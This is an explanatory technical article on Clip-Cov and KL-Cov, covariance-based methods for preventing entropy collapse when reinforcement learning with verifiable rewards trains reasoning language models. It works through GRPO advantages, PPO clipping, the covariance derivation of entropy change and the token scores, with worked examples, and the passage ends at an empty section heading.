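# Clip-Cov and KL-Cov: limiting updates on high-covariance tokens to prevent entropy collapse

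## Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov are small changes to the reinforcement learning used to train language models to reason. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed them in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* to counter entropy collapse. Early in such training, the model's output usually narrows until it answers a given problem in nearly the same way every time, and its accuracy then levels off. Both methods act on only a very small share of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

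In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and a program grades each attempt. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. Because the reward comes from a fixed rule, the model cannot raise its score by finding outputs that a learned grader would overrate. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known result and −1 if it does not. Its 17,000 training problems all have integer answers, so the matching rarely goes wrong.

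### One training step

Researchers treat the model as a policy, a probability distribution over the next token given the text so far. Each step starts with a frozen copy of the current policy. This copy, called the rollout policy and written π_old, generates several responses to every prompt in a batch. In the main runs of Cui and colleagues, a batch had 512 prompts with eight responses each, so the checking program marked 4,096 answers per batch.

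A raw reward is a poor guide to what deserves reinforcement, since a correct answer to an easy problem carries little information. What the update needs is the advantage: how much better a response scored than one would expect for that prompt. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the policy, to supply the expectation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes it from the other responses to the same prompt. For a group of eight with rewards R_1 to R_8, the advantage of response i is

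A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_8)) / std(R_1, …, R_8)

Suppose one response is correct and seven are wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.354, so the correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354 = +2.47 and each wrong one gets −0.35. The open-source framework verl, which Cui and colleagues used for their experiments, produces these values. It uses PyTorch's standard-deviation function, which by default divides the sum of squared deviations by seven rather than eight; dividing by eight would give +2.65 and −0.38. Rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages, because the normalisation cancels any shift or change of scale.

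Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. When only one of eight responses is correct, each of its tokens gets +2.47, whether the token is part of the decisive step or just a comma. When seven are correct, the tokens in those seven get +0.35 and the tokens in the incorrect one get −2.47. If all eight are correct or all eight are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient, so Cui and colleagues filter such prompts out.

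For the update itself GRPO borrows from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The central quantity is the probability ratio, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the rollout policy:

r_t = π(token t | text so far) / π_old(token t | text so far)

The ratio is 1 at the start, when the two policies are identical. Generating responses is slow, so most recipes make several updates per batch. *DAPO* samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, divides the 8,192 responses into mini-batches of 512, and makes one update per mini-batch, 16 in all. From the second update on, the policy in training differs from the one that generated the responses, and the ratios drift away from 1.

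PPO keeps that drift in check with a clip. For each token, training maximises

min( r_t · A, clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ε is usually 0.2. Take a token with a positive advantage. Once its ratio passes 1.2, the expression stops growing and the token's gradient vanishes. For a negative advantage the same happens below 0.8. The clip works only in the direction in which the advantage pushes: if a token from a good response has become less probable, its gradient stays in force and can pull it back. Nor is it a hard cap, since updates on other tokens change the same parameters and can carry a ratio past the limit. It matters a good deal all the same. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty. With a single update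 per batch, as in the original *DeepSeekMath* runs, the ratio is still 1 when the gradient is computed and the clip has no effect.

Because the limit is relative, it restricts rare tokens the most. *DAPO* illustrates this with two tokens in a good response. One has probability 0.01 and can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears. The other has probability 0.9 and a nominal limit of 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit doesn't stop it from rising to 0.999.

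Clip-higher, the remedy in *DAPO*, raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8, so rare tokens in good responses can gain more probability from each batch.

### Policy entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. At one position, with p(v) the probability of token v,

h = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

summed over the whole vocabulary. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Policy entropy, written H, is the average of h over the positions in generated text; Cui and colleagues average within each response and then across a batch of training prompts.

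If only four tokens are possible at a position and their probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 nats. If each has a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39 nats. The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture because it gives an effective number of options, which is 1.2 for the first distribution and 4 for the second. Zero entropy means there is only one option, and if entropy is zero at every position, eight sampled responses will be identical.

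When a language model generates text, it is usually uncertain about the next token at only a minority of positions. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated on competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672, slightly less than the entropy of an even choice between two tokens (0.693). The uncertain positions tended to hold words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", where an argument can change direction, while the near-certain ones tended to hold word endings and pieces of formulas. A modest average entropy can therefore come from a small number of positions where the model has a real choice, and training eliminates those choices if the average falls to zero.

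Yu, Li and Wu (2026) point out in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that average token entropy differs from the entropy of the distribution over complete responses, and that it pools successful and failed responses. In their experiments, failed responses had higher token entropy. Any training that works should therefore lower the average somewhat, because failures become rarer.

### The collapse and the curve

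In entropy collapse, entropy falls much further, to near zero. *DAPO* reports this in its first runs with plain PPO and GRPO, where the responses in some groups had become almost identical. This undermines GRPO because identical responses earn identical rewards, so the advantages vanish. The initial GRPO run on a 32-billion-parameter model scored 30% on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, compared with the 47% that DeepSeek had reached from the same base model. Entropy collapse was one of several problems the paper identified, along with noisy rewards and unstable training, so it cannot be blamed for the whole gap.

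Cui and colleagues studied entropy collapse in 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They applied reinforcement learning directly to the base models, using mathematics and code problems. They set ε to 0.2 and used no entropy bonus (a term that rewards entropy on all tokens) and no penalty for diverging from the starting model. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept declining towards zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two thirds of training produced only 7% of the accuracy gain.

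Plotting accuracy R against entropy H for each run, they found that a curve with two coefficients went through the points closely:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Since exp(H) is the effective number of options per token, the formula means that accuracy rises by a fixed amount for every option lost. The number of options can't fall below one, which it reaches at H = 0, so the predicted maximum accuracy is b − a. With illustrative values of a = 10 and b = 50 percentage points, accuracy would be 22.8% at an entropy of 1 nat, 33.5% at 0.5 and 38.9% at 0.1, with a maximum of 40%. A run that had reached 0.1 nats could therefore gain only about one more percentage point, however long it continued.

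A close fit within a run is not very surprising, because entropy falls steadily, accuracy rises steadily, both flatten out, and a flexible enough curve will fit most pairs of series like that. Prediction is a harder test, and the formula did well on it. Cui and colleagues estimated a and b from the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and forecast the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Both coefficients changed smoothly with model size. They depended on the training data but stayed the same when the team replaced GRPO with either of two other ways of estimating the advantage.

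None of this establishes that losing entropy produces the accuracy. Cui and colleagues describe the policy as trading entropy for reward, but they limit the claim to runs without intervention. They add that the relation may not be universal, because other teams had seen different entropy patterns when they used different starting models or responses from outside the current policy.

Later experiments support that caution. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. After an initial dip, entropy hovered around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still kept climbing and passed that of the untreated run, which had risen fast and stalled. So b − a is better read as the ceiling of an untreated run than as a limit on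 the model. The curve also does not carry over between training methods. Yu and colleagues compared six training objectives at two model sizes and found that ranking them by entropy did not rank them by accuracy. With one objective, entropy fell close to zero early on, yet the smaller model still solved 61% of MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, and the larger model solved 71%. They trained each configuration only once, so small differences between methods are hard to interpret, but a score of 71% with almost no entropy is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more entropy is better. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) collects similarly conflicting results, including gains from a method that deliberately minimises entropy.

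Entropy collapse is better established than the curve. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) still describes it as a consistent finding in GRPO-style training. Researchers agree less on the cause. Clipping clearly contributes. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), entropy rises when the upper limit on the ratio is removed and falls when the lower limit is removed. Jin and colleagues showed that reusing a batch amplifies the existing trend. Going from one update per batch to two and then four made entropy fall faster under the standard limits and rise faster under clip-higher, while average accuracy on the in-domain test sets improved by less than a percentage point. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists other possible causes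 from recent work, including tokens with positive advantages and premature confidence at a few decisive points in the reasoning.

Cui and colleagues attributed the change in entropy to the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. They found that a few tokens contribute far more to this covariance than the rest, and proposed limiting updates on those tokens alone. Clip-Cov drops the gradient of some of them, chosen at random, while KL-Cov penalises movement away from the rollout policy on the tokens with the highest covariance.

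## Why covariance predicts the change in entropy

Jiacai Liu's 2025 blog post, *How does RL policy entropy converge during iteration?*, derives the link between covariance and entropy with a short piece of calculus. Cui and colleagues build on that derivation. They start from a result that holds for any model that computes probabilities with a softmax, as language models do, and then add a rule for how training changes the scores that go into the softmax. The starting result is nearly exact for small updates, so most of the doubt concerns the added rule.

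### From logits to entropy

For each prefix, meaning the prompt and the text so far, a language model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, written z, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount Δz_a. A higher logit for one token enlarges that token's numerator but also the denominator that all tokens share, so only relative changes matter. Differentiating ln π(a) gives

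Δ ln π(a) ≈ Δz_a − Σ_b π(b) Δz_b

The sum on the right is the average logit change, weighted by each token's probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, the two terms cancel and the probabilities don't change.

When the probabilities shift slightly, the entropy at this prefix, h = −Σ_a π(a) ln π(a), changes by

Δh ≈ −Σ_a Δπ(a) ln π(a) − Σ_a Δπ(a)

The last sum is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. In the remaining sum, Δπ(a) is approximately π(a) times Δ ln π(a). Putting in the expression for Δ ln π(a) leaves

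Δh ≈ −Σ_a π(a) ln π(a) (Δz_a − Σ_b π(b) Δz_b) = −Cov(ln π, Δz)

To first order, the entropy change at a prefix is minus the covariance between each token's log-probability and the change in its logit, taken over the whole vocabulary at that prefix. Entropy falls if the update mainly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, and rises if it mainly raises those of unlikely tokens.

### From advantages to logits

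How the logits change depends on the training algorithm. Cui and colleagues derive this change for two algorithms, assuming that each pair of prefix and token has its own logit, which training can adjust independently of the others.

Policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, raises the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to its advantage. On average over everything the policy might sample, the gradient for the logit of token a is

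Σ_b π(b) A(b) (1[a = b] − π(a)) = π(a) (A(a) − Σ_b π(b) A(b))

where 1[a = b] equals 1 if a and b are the same token and 0 otherwise. An exact advantage measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice at that prefix. The advantages therefore average out to zero and the last sum disappears. With learning rate η,

Δz_a = η π(a) A(a), and so Δh ≈ −η Cov(ln π, π A)

Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how far it moves the output distribution, where ordinary policy gradient goes by how far it moves the parameters. The logit of a rare token hardly affects the distribution, so it can move further within a step of the same size, and the factor π(a) drops out:

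Δz_a = η A(a), and so Δh ≈ −η Cov(ln π, A)

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov rest on this natural-gradient version, which Cui and colleagues credit to Liu.

### A three-token example

Suppose a prefix has three possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.802 nats. The example uses natural policy gradient with a step size of 0.1 and compares advantages of (1, −1, −1), which favor the most likely token, with advantages of (−1, −1, 1), which favor the rarest. For each token, the table shows the product of its log-probability and advantage, each with its mean subtracted, weighted by the token's probability.

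| Probability | Log-probability minus mean | Advantage minus mean, likely token good | Contribution to covariance | Advantage minus mean, rarest token good | Contribution to covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.445 | +0.6 | +0.187 | −0.2 | −0.062 |
| 0.2 | −0.808 | −1.4 | +0.226 | −0.2 | +0.032 |
| 0.1 | −1.501 | −1.4 | +0.210 | +1.8 | −0.270 |
| Total | | | +0.623 | | −0.300 |

Multiplying the covariances by −0.1 gives predicted entropy changes of −0.062 and +0.030. The exact changes come from adding 0.1 times the advantages to the logits and recomputing the softmax. When the likely token is good, the probabilities become 0.740, 0.173 and 0.087, and entropy changes by −0.064. When the rarest token is good, they become 0.685, 0.196 and 0.119, and entropy changes by +0.031. The approximation is off by about 2% in both cases. It is less accurate for a step ten times as large, where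 the predictions are −0.62 and +0.30 and the exact changes are −0.55 and +0.18, but the signs are still right.

When the likely token is good, about 70% of the covariance comes from the two unlikely tokens, which have below-average log-probabilities and below-average advantages. Lowering the probability of a rare bad token sharpens the distribution, as does raising the probability of a common good one. Yu and colleagues note that in real training, too, a large positive contribution to the covariance need not come from a confident token in a correct answer.

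Ordinary policy gradient moves entropy in the same directions here but less far, by −0.020 and +0.006 once the advantages have zero mean.

### The effect of one sampled token

Both formulas require an advantage for every token in the vocabulary. GRPO supplies one only for the token that the rollout policy happened to sample, and Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, point out that the others are hard to estimate. They calculate what a single sampled token k does to the entropy at its prefix. Let α be the learning rate times the probability ratio times the advantage. The update changes the logit of k by α(1 − π(k)) and that of every other token b by −απ(b). The entropy change is then

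Δh ≈ −α (S_k − Σ_b π(b) S_b), where S_b = π(b) (ln π(b) + h)

In the three-token example, rewarding the 0.7 token lowers entropy by 0.14α, while rewarding the 0.2 token raises it by 0.33α and rewarding the 0.1 token raises it by 0.32α. A penalty has the opposite effect. If only the sampled token's logit changed, a reward would lower entropy when the token's probability exceeded exp(−h), which is one divided by the effective number of options. This threshold is 0.45 in the example.

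The policy samples the 0.7 token far more often than the others, which exactly offsets its smaller effect: 0.7 × 0.14 equals 0.2 × 0.33 plus 0.1 × 0.32, apart from rounding. Wang and colleagues prove that this cancellation holds for any distribution. If every token the policy might sample at a prefix received the same advantage, entropy there would not change on average, to first order. A steady decline therefore requires advantages that tend to be higher for more likely tokens, and the covariance measures that tendency. Cui and colleagues attribute the tendency to calibration, because early in training the responses the model is most confident in are also more often correct.

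Two groups tested the direction of the effect by intervening in training. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 instruct models and found that, in responses with positive advantages, entropy fell when they kept only the updates on tokens above the threshold and rose when they kept only those below it. Both results reversed in responses with negative advantages.

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the four combinations of high or low probability and positive or negative advantage in separate runs. One run removed the updates for a random 10% of the tokens with probability above 0.8 and a positive advantage, and another did the same for tokens with probability below 0.2 and a negative advantage. The other two runs doubled the weight of 10% of the likely tokens with negative advantages and 10% of the unlikely tokens with positive advantages, respectively.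 All four changes raised entropy above that of standard GRPO, as the theory predicts. These experiments are better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the updates and measured the effect on entropy.

The same reasoning explains why the clipping limits affect entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* estimates that, in a clip-higher run, the upper limit mostly blocked updates that would have raised entropy, and the lower limit mostly blocked updates that would have lowered it.

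### The assumptions

Deriving the change in entropy from the change in logits requires little more than the assumption that updates are small. The result applies to a fixed prefix, but policy entropy is an average over the prefixes the policy generates, and these shift slightly after an update. Cui and colleagues leave this shift out of the calculation.

Independent logits are a much stronger assumption. A language model computes all its logits from shared parameters, so an update that makes "therefore" more likely in one proof can also make it more likely in thousands of other contexts. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse* makes the assumption on the grounds that the exact entropy change is intractable for a large model. The lemma still holds with shared parameters, provided that Δz stands for the actual logit changes, but those changes can't be determined from the advantages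 at a single prefix.

The formulas also assume plain gradient descent, in which each parameter moves by the learning rate times its gradient. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which averages gradients over recent steps and rescales each parameter's step based on the size of its past gradients. How much a logit changes then depends partly on earlier batches and may not be proportional to the current advantage.

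Cui and colleagues acknowledge that developers rarely use natural policy gradient on language models, because it requires slow second-order computation. They apply its formula to PPO-style training because both methods restrict how far the policy can move in one update. The analogy is fairly loose, because when the probability ratio is 1, the gradient of the PPO objective is just the ordinary policy gradient, with the factor π(a) still in it. In the three-token example, the natural-gradient formula gave effects three to five times as large as the ordinary one. The two formulas can also predict opposite changes in entropy. With advantages of 0, 1 and −2 for the same three tokens, the covariance is +0.139 under natural policy gradient and −0.002 under ordinary policy gradient.

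GRPO's advantages don't average to zero at each prefix either, because each one is assigned to a whole response. Near the end of a correct solution, almost any continuation leads to the right answer and gets a positive advantage. In principle this doesn't affect the natural-gradient formula, since adding a constant to every advantage at a prefix leaves the covariance unchanged. Adding a constant can, however, change the result of the ordinary formula.

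### Tests against measured entropy

Cui and colleagues checked the theory on Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO with a single update per batch and no clipping. They treated the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action, so they computed each covariance over the sampled responses to one prompt. They averaged each response's log-probability over its tokens so that length alone would not make a response look improbable. They used the ordinary policy-gradient formula and averaged the covariances across the prompts in a batch.

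The covariance curve closely resembled the curve of entropy lost per step. Both started high and then settled at a lower level. The covariance stayed positive throughout, consistent with the continuing decline in entropy. It was also higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, which makes sense if the model's confidence predicts correctness less well on hard prompts.

This evidence supports the prediction, but the test is easy to pass because any two quantities that start high and decay will look alike on a plot. The curves match more in their overall trend than at individual steps. They also measure different things, since the covariance is measured on whole responses and the entropy is averaged over tokens.

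*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse* makes a similar comparison at the token level. For each step of GRPO training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it sums first-order estimates of the entropy change at every token. The sum was strongly negative for the first 50 steps, while entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, and then the sum also approached zero. The early agreement is more informative than the later agreement, because entropy that is already close to zero can hardly fall further.

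Jin and colleagues found very little relation between the covariance and the entropy lost from step to step. They recorded the covariance over sampled tokens, once with each formula, in five GRPO setups on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which included one and four updates per batch, and training only on tokens with non-negative advantages or only on those with non-positive advantages. They then computed rank correlations with the entropy lost at each step, where 1 means that two series rank the steps identically and 0 means no relation. Both series fluctuated a good deal, and the correlations were generally small. Jin and colleagues suspect that AdamW is the reason, because the theory assumes plain gradient descent when it derives the logit changes.

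The most successful test avoids that problem by measuring the logit changes directly. Yu and colleagues saved checkpoints during 11 training runs on two Qwen2.5 models, which gave 44 transitions between consecutive checkpoints. For each transition, they computed the covariance between the actual logit changes and log-probability over the full vocabulary, used it to predict the change in entropy, and compared the prediction with the observed change. The predicted sign was right in 42 cases. The predictions explained 94% of the variance in the observed changes (R² = 0.937), with a slope of 0.993 (ideally 1) and a median relative error of 12.7%.

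Runs average four transitions, so each transition covers a long stretch of training. The formula is meant for small steps, which makes its accuracy here impressive. But the test doesn't show what caused the logit changes. The measured changes include the effects of AdamW, shared parameters and clipping, and the calculation doesn't use advantages. Yu and colleagues describe the analysis as diagnostic rather than causal.

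These results are compatible because the three teams measured different things. Yu and colleagues tested the step from logits to entropy, which is nearly a mathematical identity when the changes are small enough. Cui and colleagues used advantages in place of logit changes, but compared responses to the same prompt and looked at the trend over a whole run. Jin and colleagues used the same kind of substitute for individual tokens and tested how well it predicted each step separately. Covariance could therefore explain why entropy declines over hundreds of steps and still predict the next step poorly.

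AdamW is probably not the main reason for the weak correlations. Hao and colleagues compared the covariance-based estimate of Cui and colleagues with the true entropy change at individual tokens in three Qwen2.5 models, and found rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.08. Their own estimator also assumes independent logits and plain gradient steps, but it includes the entropy at each prefix and reached 0.61 to 0.72. They say the covariance estimate did poorly because it treats different prefixes in a batch as equivalent.

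Some pooling across prefixes is hard to avoid, because a covariance needs at least two observations and nearly every prefix in a batch occurs only once, with one sampled token. But a covariance across prefixes can be positive when the theory predicts no entropy change at any of them. For example, a successful response with advantage +1 might contain a prefix where the next token has probability 1, and so log-probability 0. A failed response with advantage −1 might contain a prefix where two tokens each have probability 0.5, and so log-probability −0.69, and either would have led to failure. The advantage at each prefix is the same whichever token is sampled, so the covariance there is zero, but the covariance across the two sampled tokens is +0.35. Real batches probably have the same upward bias, since failed responses had higher token entropy in the experiments of Yu and colleagues.

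## Scoring the tokens in a batch

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov both start by giving every token in a batch a covariance score. Cui and colleagues define it as the product of two differences:

score_i = (ln π(y_i) − mean of ln π) × (A_i − mean of A)

Here y_i is a sampled token, π(y_i) is its probability given the text before it, and A_i is the advantage of the response it belongs to. Both means run over all tokens in the batch. If the mean log-probability is −0.3 and the mean advantage is zero, a token with probability 0.05 in a response with advantage −0.94 scores (−3.0 + 0.3) × (−0.94), or about 2.5. Clip-Cov picks tokens at random from those with scores within a high range, and KL-Cov picks the tokens with the highest scores.

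### From the theorem to the score

The theorem about entropy change averages over every possible next token at one position, whereas the score compares sampled tokens from different positions, responses and prompts.

Cui and colleagues equate the expected score with the covariance in the theorem, but the two differ. The average log-probability at a position is −h, the negative of its entropy, so the law of total covariance gives

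expected score = average over positions of Cov(ln π, A) + Cov across positions of (−h, Ā)

where Ā is the average advantage at a position. The theorem contains only the covariance within positions. The extra term is positive if successful responses have lower entropy than failed ones, which is the upward bias described above.

For a single token, the choice of baseline can even reverse the meaning of the score. If the batch mean is −0.3, a token with probability 0.25 in a failed response with advantage −2.47 scores 2.7 regardless of the alternatives at its position, but the effect of suppressing it depends heavily on those alternatives. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for the effect of one sampled token as the one given earlier. The last column below uses this formula, in units of the learning rate times the probability ratio times the size of the advantage.

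| Other tokens at the position | Score | Log-probability minus the position's own mean | Entropy change, first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with probability 0.75 | 2.7 | −0.82 | −0.31 |
| Three with probability 0.25 each | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifteen with probability 0.05 each | 2.7 | +1.21 | +0.24 |

The token in the last row is the most likely one at its position, so lowering its probability flattens the distribution. A method that blocks this update because of the token's high score prevents an increase in entropy.

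*Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing each log-probability with the mean at its own position and dividing the result by the entropy there. This requires the entropy at every position, whereas the covariance score needs only the sampled token's log-probability.

A check by Luo and colleagues gives an estimate of how often a batch-wide comparison goes wrong. Their method ranks the tokens of successful responses across the whole batch and selects the least likely 10%, assuming that reinforcing these raises entropy. When they compared the selection with the exact threshold at each position, about 60% of the selected tokens were on the right side of the threshold early in training, and about 95% were later. The check covers only successful responses, but it suggests that batch-wide ranking is least reliable early in training, when most of the entropy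 disappears.

### The distribution of scores

Cui and colleagues published the scores for Qwen2.5-7B at the first training step. The groups in the table are nested, so the top 2% includes the top 0.2%. The last column is calculated from their averages.

| Tokens | Mean score | Share of the top half's total |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 | 1.5% |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 | 8% |
| Top 2% | 1.385 | 36% |
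| Top 20% | 0.351 | 92% |
| Top 50% | 0.152 | 100% |
| All | 0.003 | |

The top 0.02% of tokens, or 200 in a batch of a million, have a mean score nearly 1,900 times the overall mean. Cui and colleagues conclude that such outliers play a dominant part in triggering entropy collapse.

Comparing the outliers with the overall mean exaggerates their importance, because positive and negative scores nearly cancel, which makes that mean tiny. The top half of tokens averages +0.152, so the bottom half must average about −0.146. The top 0.02% of tokens contributes at most 1.5% of the sum of positive scores, and the top 2% contributes up to about a third. These shares aren't enough to predict how much a small intervention will change a training run, because the score is an imperfect guide to how an update affects entropy.

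### The four sign combinations

A score is positive when both differences have the same sign. The signs of the two differences give four cases, which Hao and colleagues name after their roles in training. "Likely" and "unlikely" mean relative to the batch mean.

| Token | Response | Score | Usual effect on entropy | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Successful | Positive | Falls | Exploitation |
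| Unlikely | Failed | Positive | Falls | Suppression |
| Unlikely | Successful | Negative | Rises | Exploration |
| Likely | Failed | Negative | Rises | Error correction |

*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) arrives at the same four cases for PPO-style training, but adds that a token has no effect once clipping has removed its gradient. Cui and colleagues measured the average score of the unlikely tokens in successful responses that clip-higher adds to the update, and found it was small and negative, as expected, at about −0.03.

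Explanations of the two methods tend to focus on exploitation. In summarising their theory, Cui and colleagues say that entropy falls when a likely action has a high advantage, though they also mention that an unlikely action with a low advantage has the same effect. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), who use KL-Cov in training without answer checking, describe both ways a token can get a high score. They blame likely tokens with high advantages for entropy collapse and say that unlikely tokens with low advantages contribute "no effective gradient learning".

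That last statement seems to conflict with the gradient, which changes a sampled token's own logit in proportion to 1 − π. At equal advantage, a token with probability 0.05 therefore gets a logit update 19 times as large as a token with probability 0.95. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) addresses the opposite concern, that GRPO gives unlikely tokens too much influence because their gradients are larger.

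### Which tokens can score high

The score has a maximum in one of the two positive cases. A probability can't exceed 1, so a log-probability can't exceed zero. If the batch mean is −0.3, a token with probability 1 is only 0.3 above the mean, and its score in a successful response is at most 0.3 times the advantage. The largest advantage in a group of eight is 2.47, which gives a maximum score of 0.74 (or 0.79 if the standard deviation divides by eight rather than seven).

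Unlikely tokens have no such limit, because a log-probability can be arbitrarily far below the mean. In a failed response with advantage −1, a token scores 1 if its probability is about 27% and 5 if it is about 0.5%. The next table gives the corresponding values for real groups of eight, again with a mean log-probability of −0.3 and a mean advantage of zero.

| Correct responses in the group | Highest possible score in a correct response | Probability that gives a score of 1 in a wrong response | Probability that gives a score of 5 in a wrong response |
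|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.74 | 4.4% | 0.00005% |
| 4 of 8 | 0.28 | 25% | 0.35% |
| 7 of 8 | 0.11 | 49% | 9.8% |

So extreme scores belong mostly to unlikely tokens in failed responses, and they are easiest to reach when the model fails a problem it usually solves. This follows from the definition rather than from measurement, and it holds for any model under the stated conditions.

The maximum score depends on the policy's entropy and the group size. When the policy samples at temperature 1, the mean log-probability of the sampled tokens estimates minus the policy entropy, so the maximum score in a successful response is roughly the entropy times the advantage. If only one of eight responses succeeds, a likely token in it can reach a score of 1 when entropy is above about 0.4 nats, which is possible early in training or when an intervention keeps entropy up. With 16 responses, as in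 *DAPO*, the largest advantage rises to 3.75, so 0.27 nats is enough.

The mean advantage may also not be zero. Advantages sum to zero across the responses in a group, but a batch mean over tokens gives longer responses more weight. If the failed responses to a prompt are longer than the successful ones, the mean falls below zero and tokens in the successful ones score slightly higher. A mean of −0.2 would raise the maximum in the example from 0.74 to 0.80.

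None of these exceptions is likely to explain the most extreme scores in Qwen2.5-7B. The top 0.02% of tokens have an average score of 5.654. For a token the policy was certain of, with an advantage of 2.47, to reach that score, the policy would need an entropy of 2.3 nats, equivalent to choosing among about ten equally likely options at every token. An unlikely token in a failed response, with an advantage of −2.47, reaches the same score if the policy gave it a probability of 7.5%.

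Yu and colleagues found the pattern expected from this limit. In the trained models that had not broken down, they measured the share of positive covariance that came from the top 1% of sampled tokens, treating successful and failed responses separately. The share was between 5% and 18% in successful responses, depending on the training objective and model size, and between 70% and 99% in failed ones. The untrained models already showed the difference. The share was 2.4% in successful responses and 61.2% in failed ones for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 2.7% and 43.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

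A likely explanation is that successful responses contain many nearly certain tokens with similar, small scores, so no small group can hold most of the total. But Yu and colleagues set the top-1% cutoff separately for successful and failed responses, so their figures show how concentrated the covariance is within each set, not how much each set contributes overall or how many tokens from each would pass a common cutoff. The highest figures also come from GTPO, an objective whose runs had so many tied values that the "top 1%" in failed responses contained 58–59% of the tokens. Without GTPO, the ranges are 5–13% for successful responses and 70–93% for failed ones, so the difference remains large. All the results come from one model family and one training run per configuration.

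### Why suppressing an unlikely token sharpens the distribution

When training lowers the probability of one token, the total probability of the others rises by the same amount. Under the logit changes given earlier for a single sampled token, each of the other logits rises in proportion to its token's probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest logit increase.

In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, suppose that the policy samples the 0.1 token in a failed response, and that the learning rate times the advantage is −0.5, which is far larger than in a real step but makes the effect visible. The three logits change by +0.35, +0.10 and −0.45, and the probabilities become 0.777, 0.173 and 0.050. Entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.65 nats. The middle token also loses probability, although the policy didn't sample it and there was no evidence that it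 was wrong. Only the token that was already most likely gains probability, whether or not it leads to a correct answer.

Training runs confirm that this case matters. Hao and colleagues raised entropy by removing updates on some unlikely tokens in failed responses, and the effect grew as the share they removed rose from 5% to 20%. In separate runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Luo and colleagues weakened the updates on each of the two entropy-lowering groups, and both changes slowed the collapse. The lower clipping limit also blocks some updates on unlikely tokens in failed responses, which fits the finding in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that this limit raises entropy.

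Hao and colleagues also trained one policy only on successful responses and another only on failed ones. Entropy collapsed quickly with successes alone and stayed high with failures alone, so failed responses do not explain the collapse as a whole. They also contain many likely tokens, and pushing those down raises entropy. Successful responses contain many likely tokens whose individual scores are small but whose effects add up. A method that selects tokens with extreme scores will mostly miss these.

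*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) seems to contradict this, because it attributes the reduction in entropy mainly to failed responses. It reports that failed responses have higher entropy, and that tokens found only in failed responses lose entropy fastest. These findings show where entropy falls, but Hao and colleagues changed the updates, so their experiments are better evidence about which updates reduce it.

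### The words behind the scores

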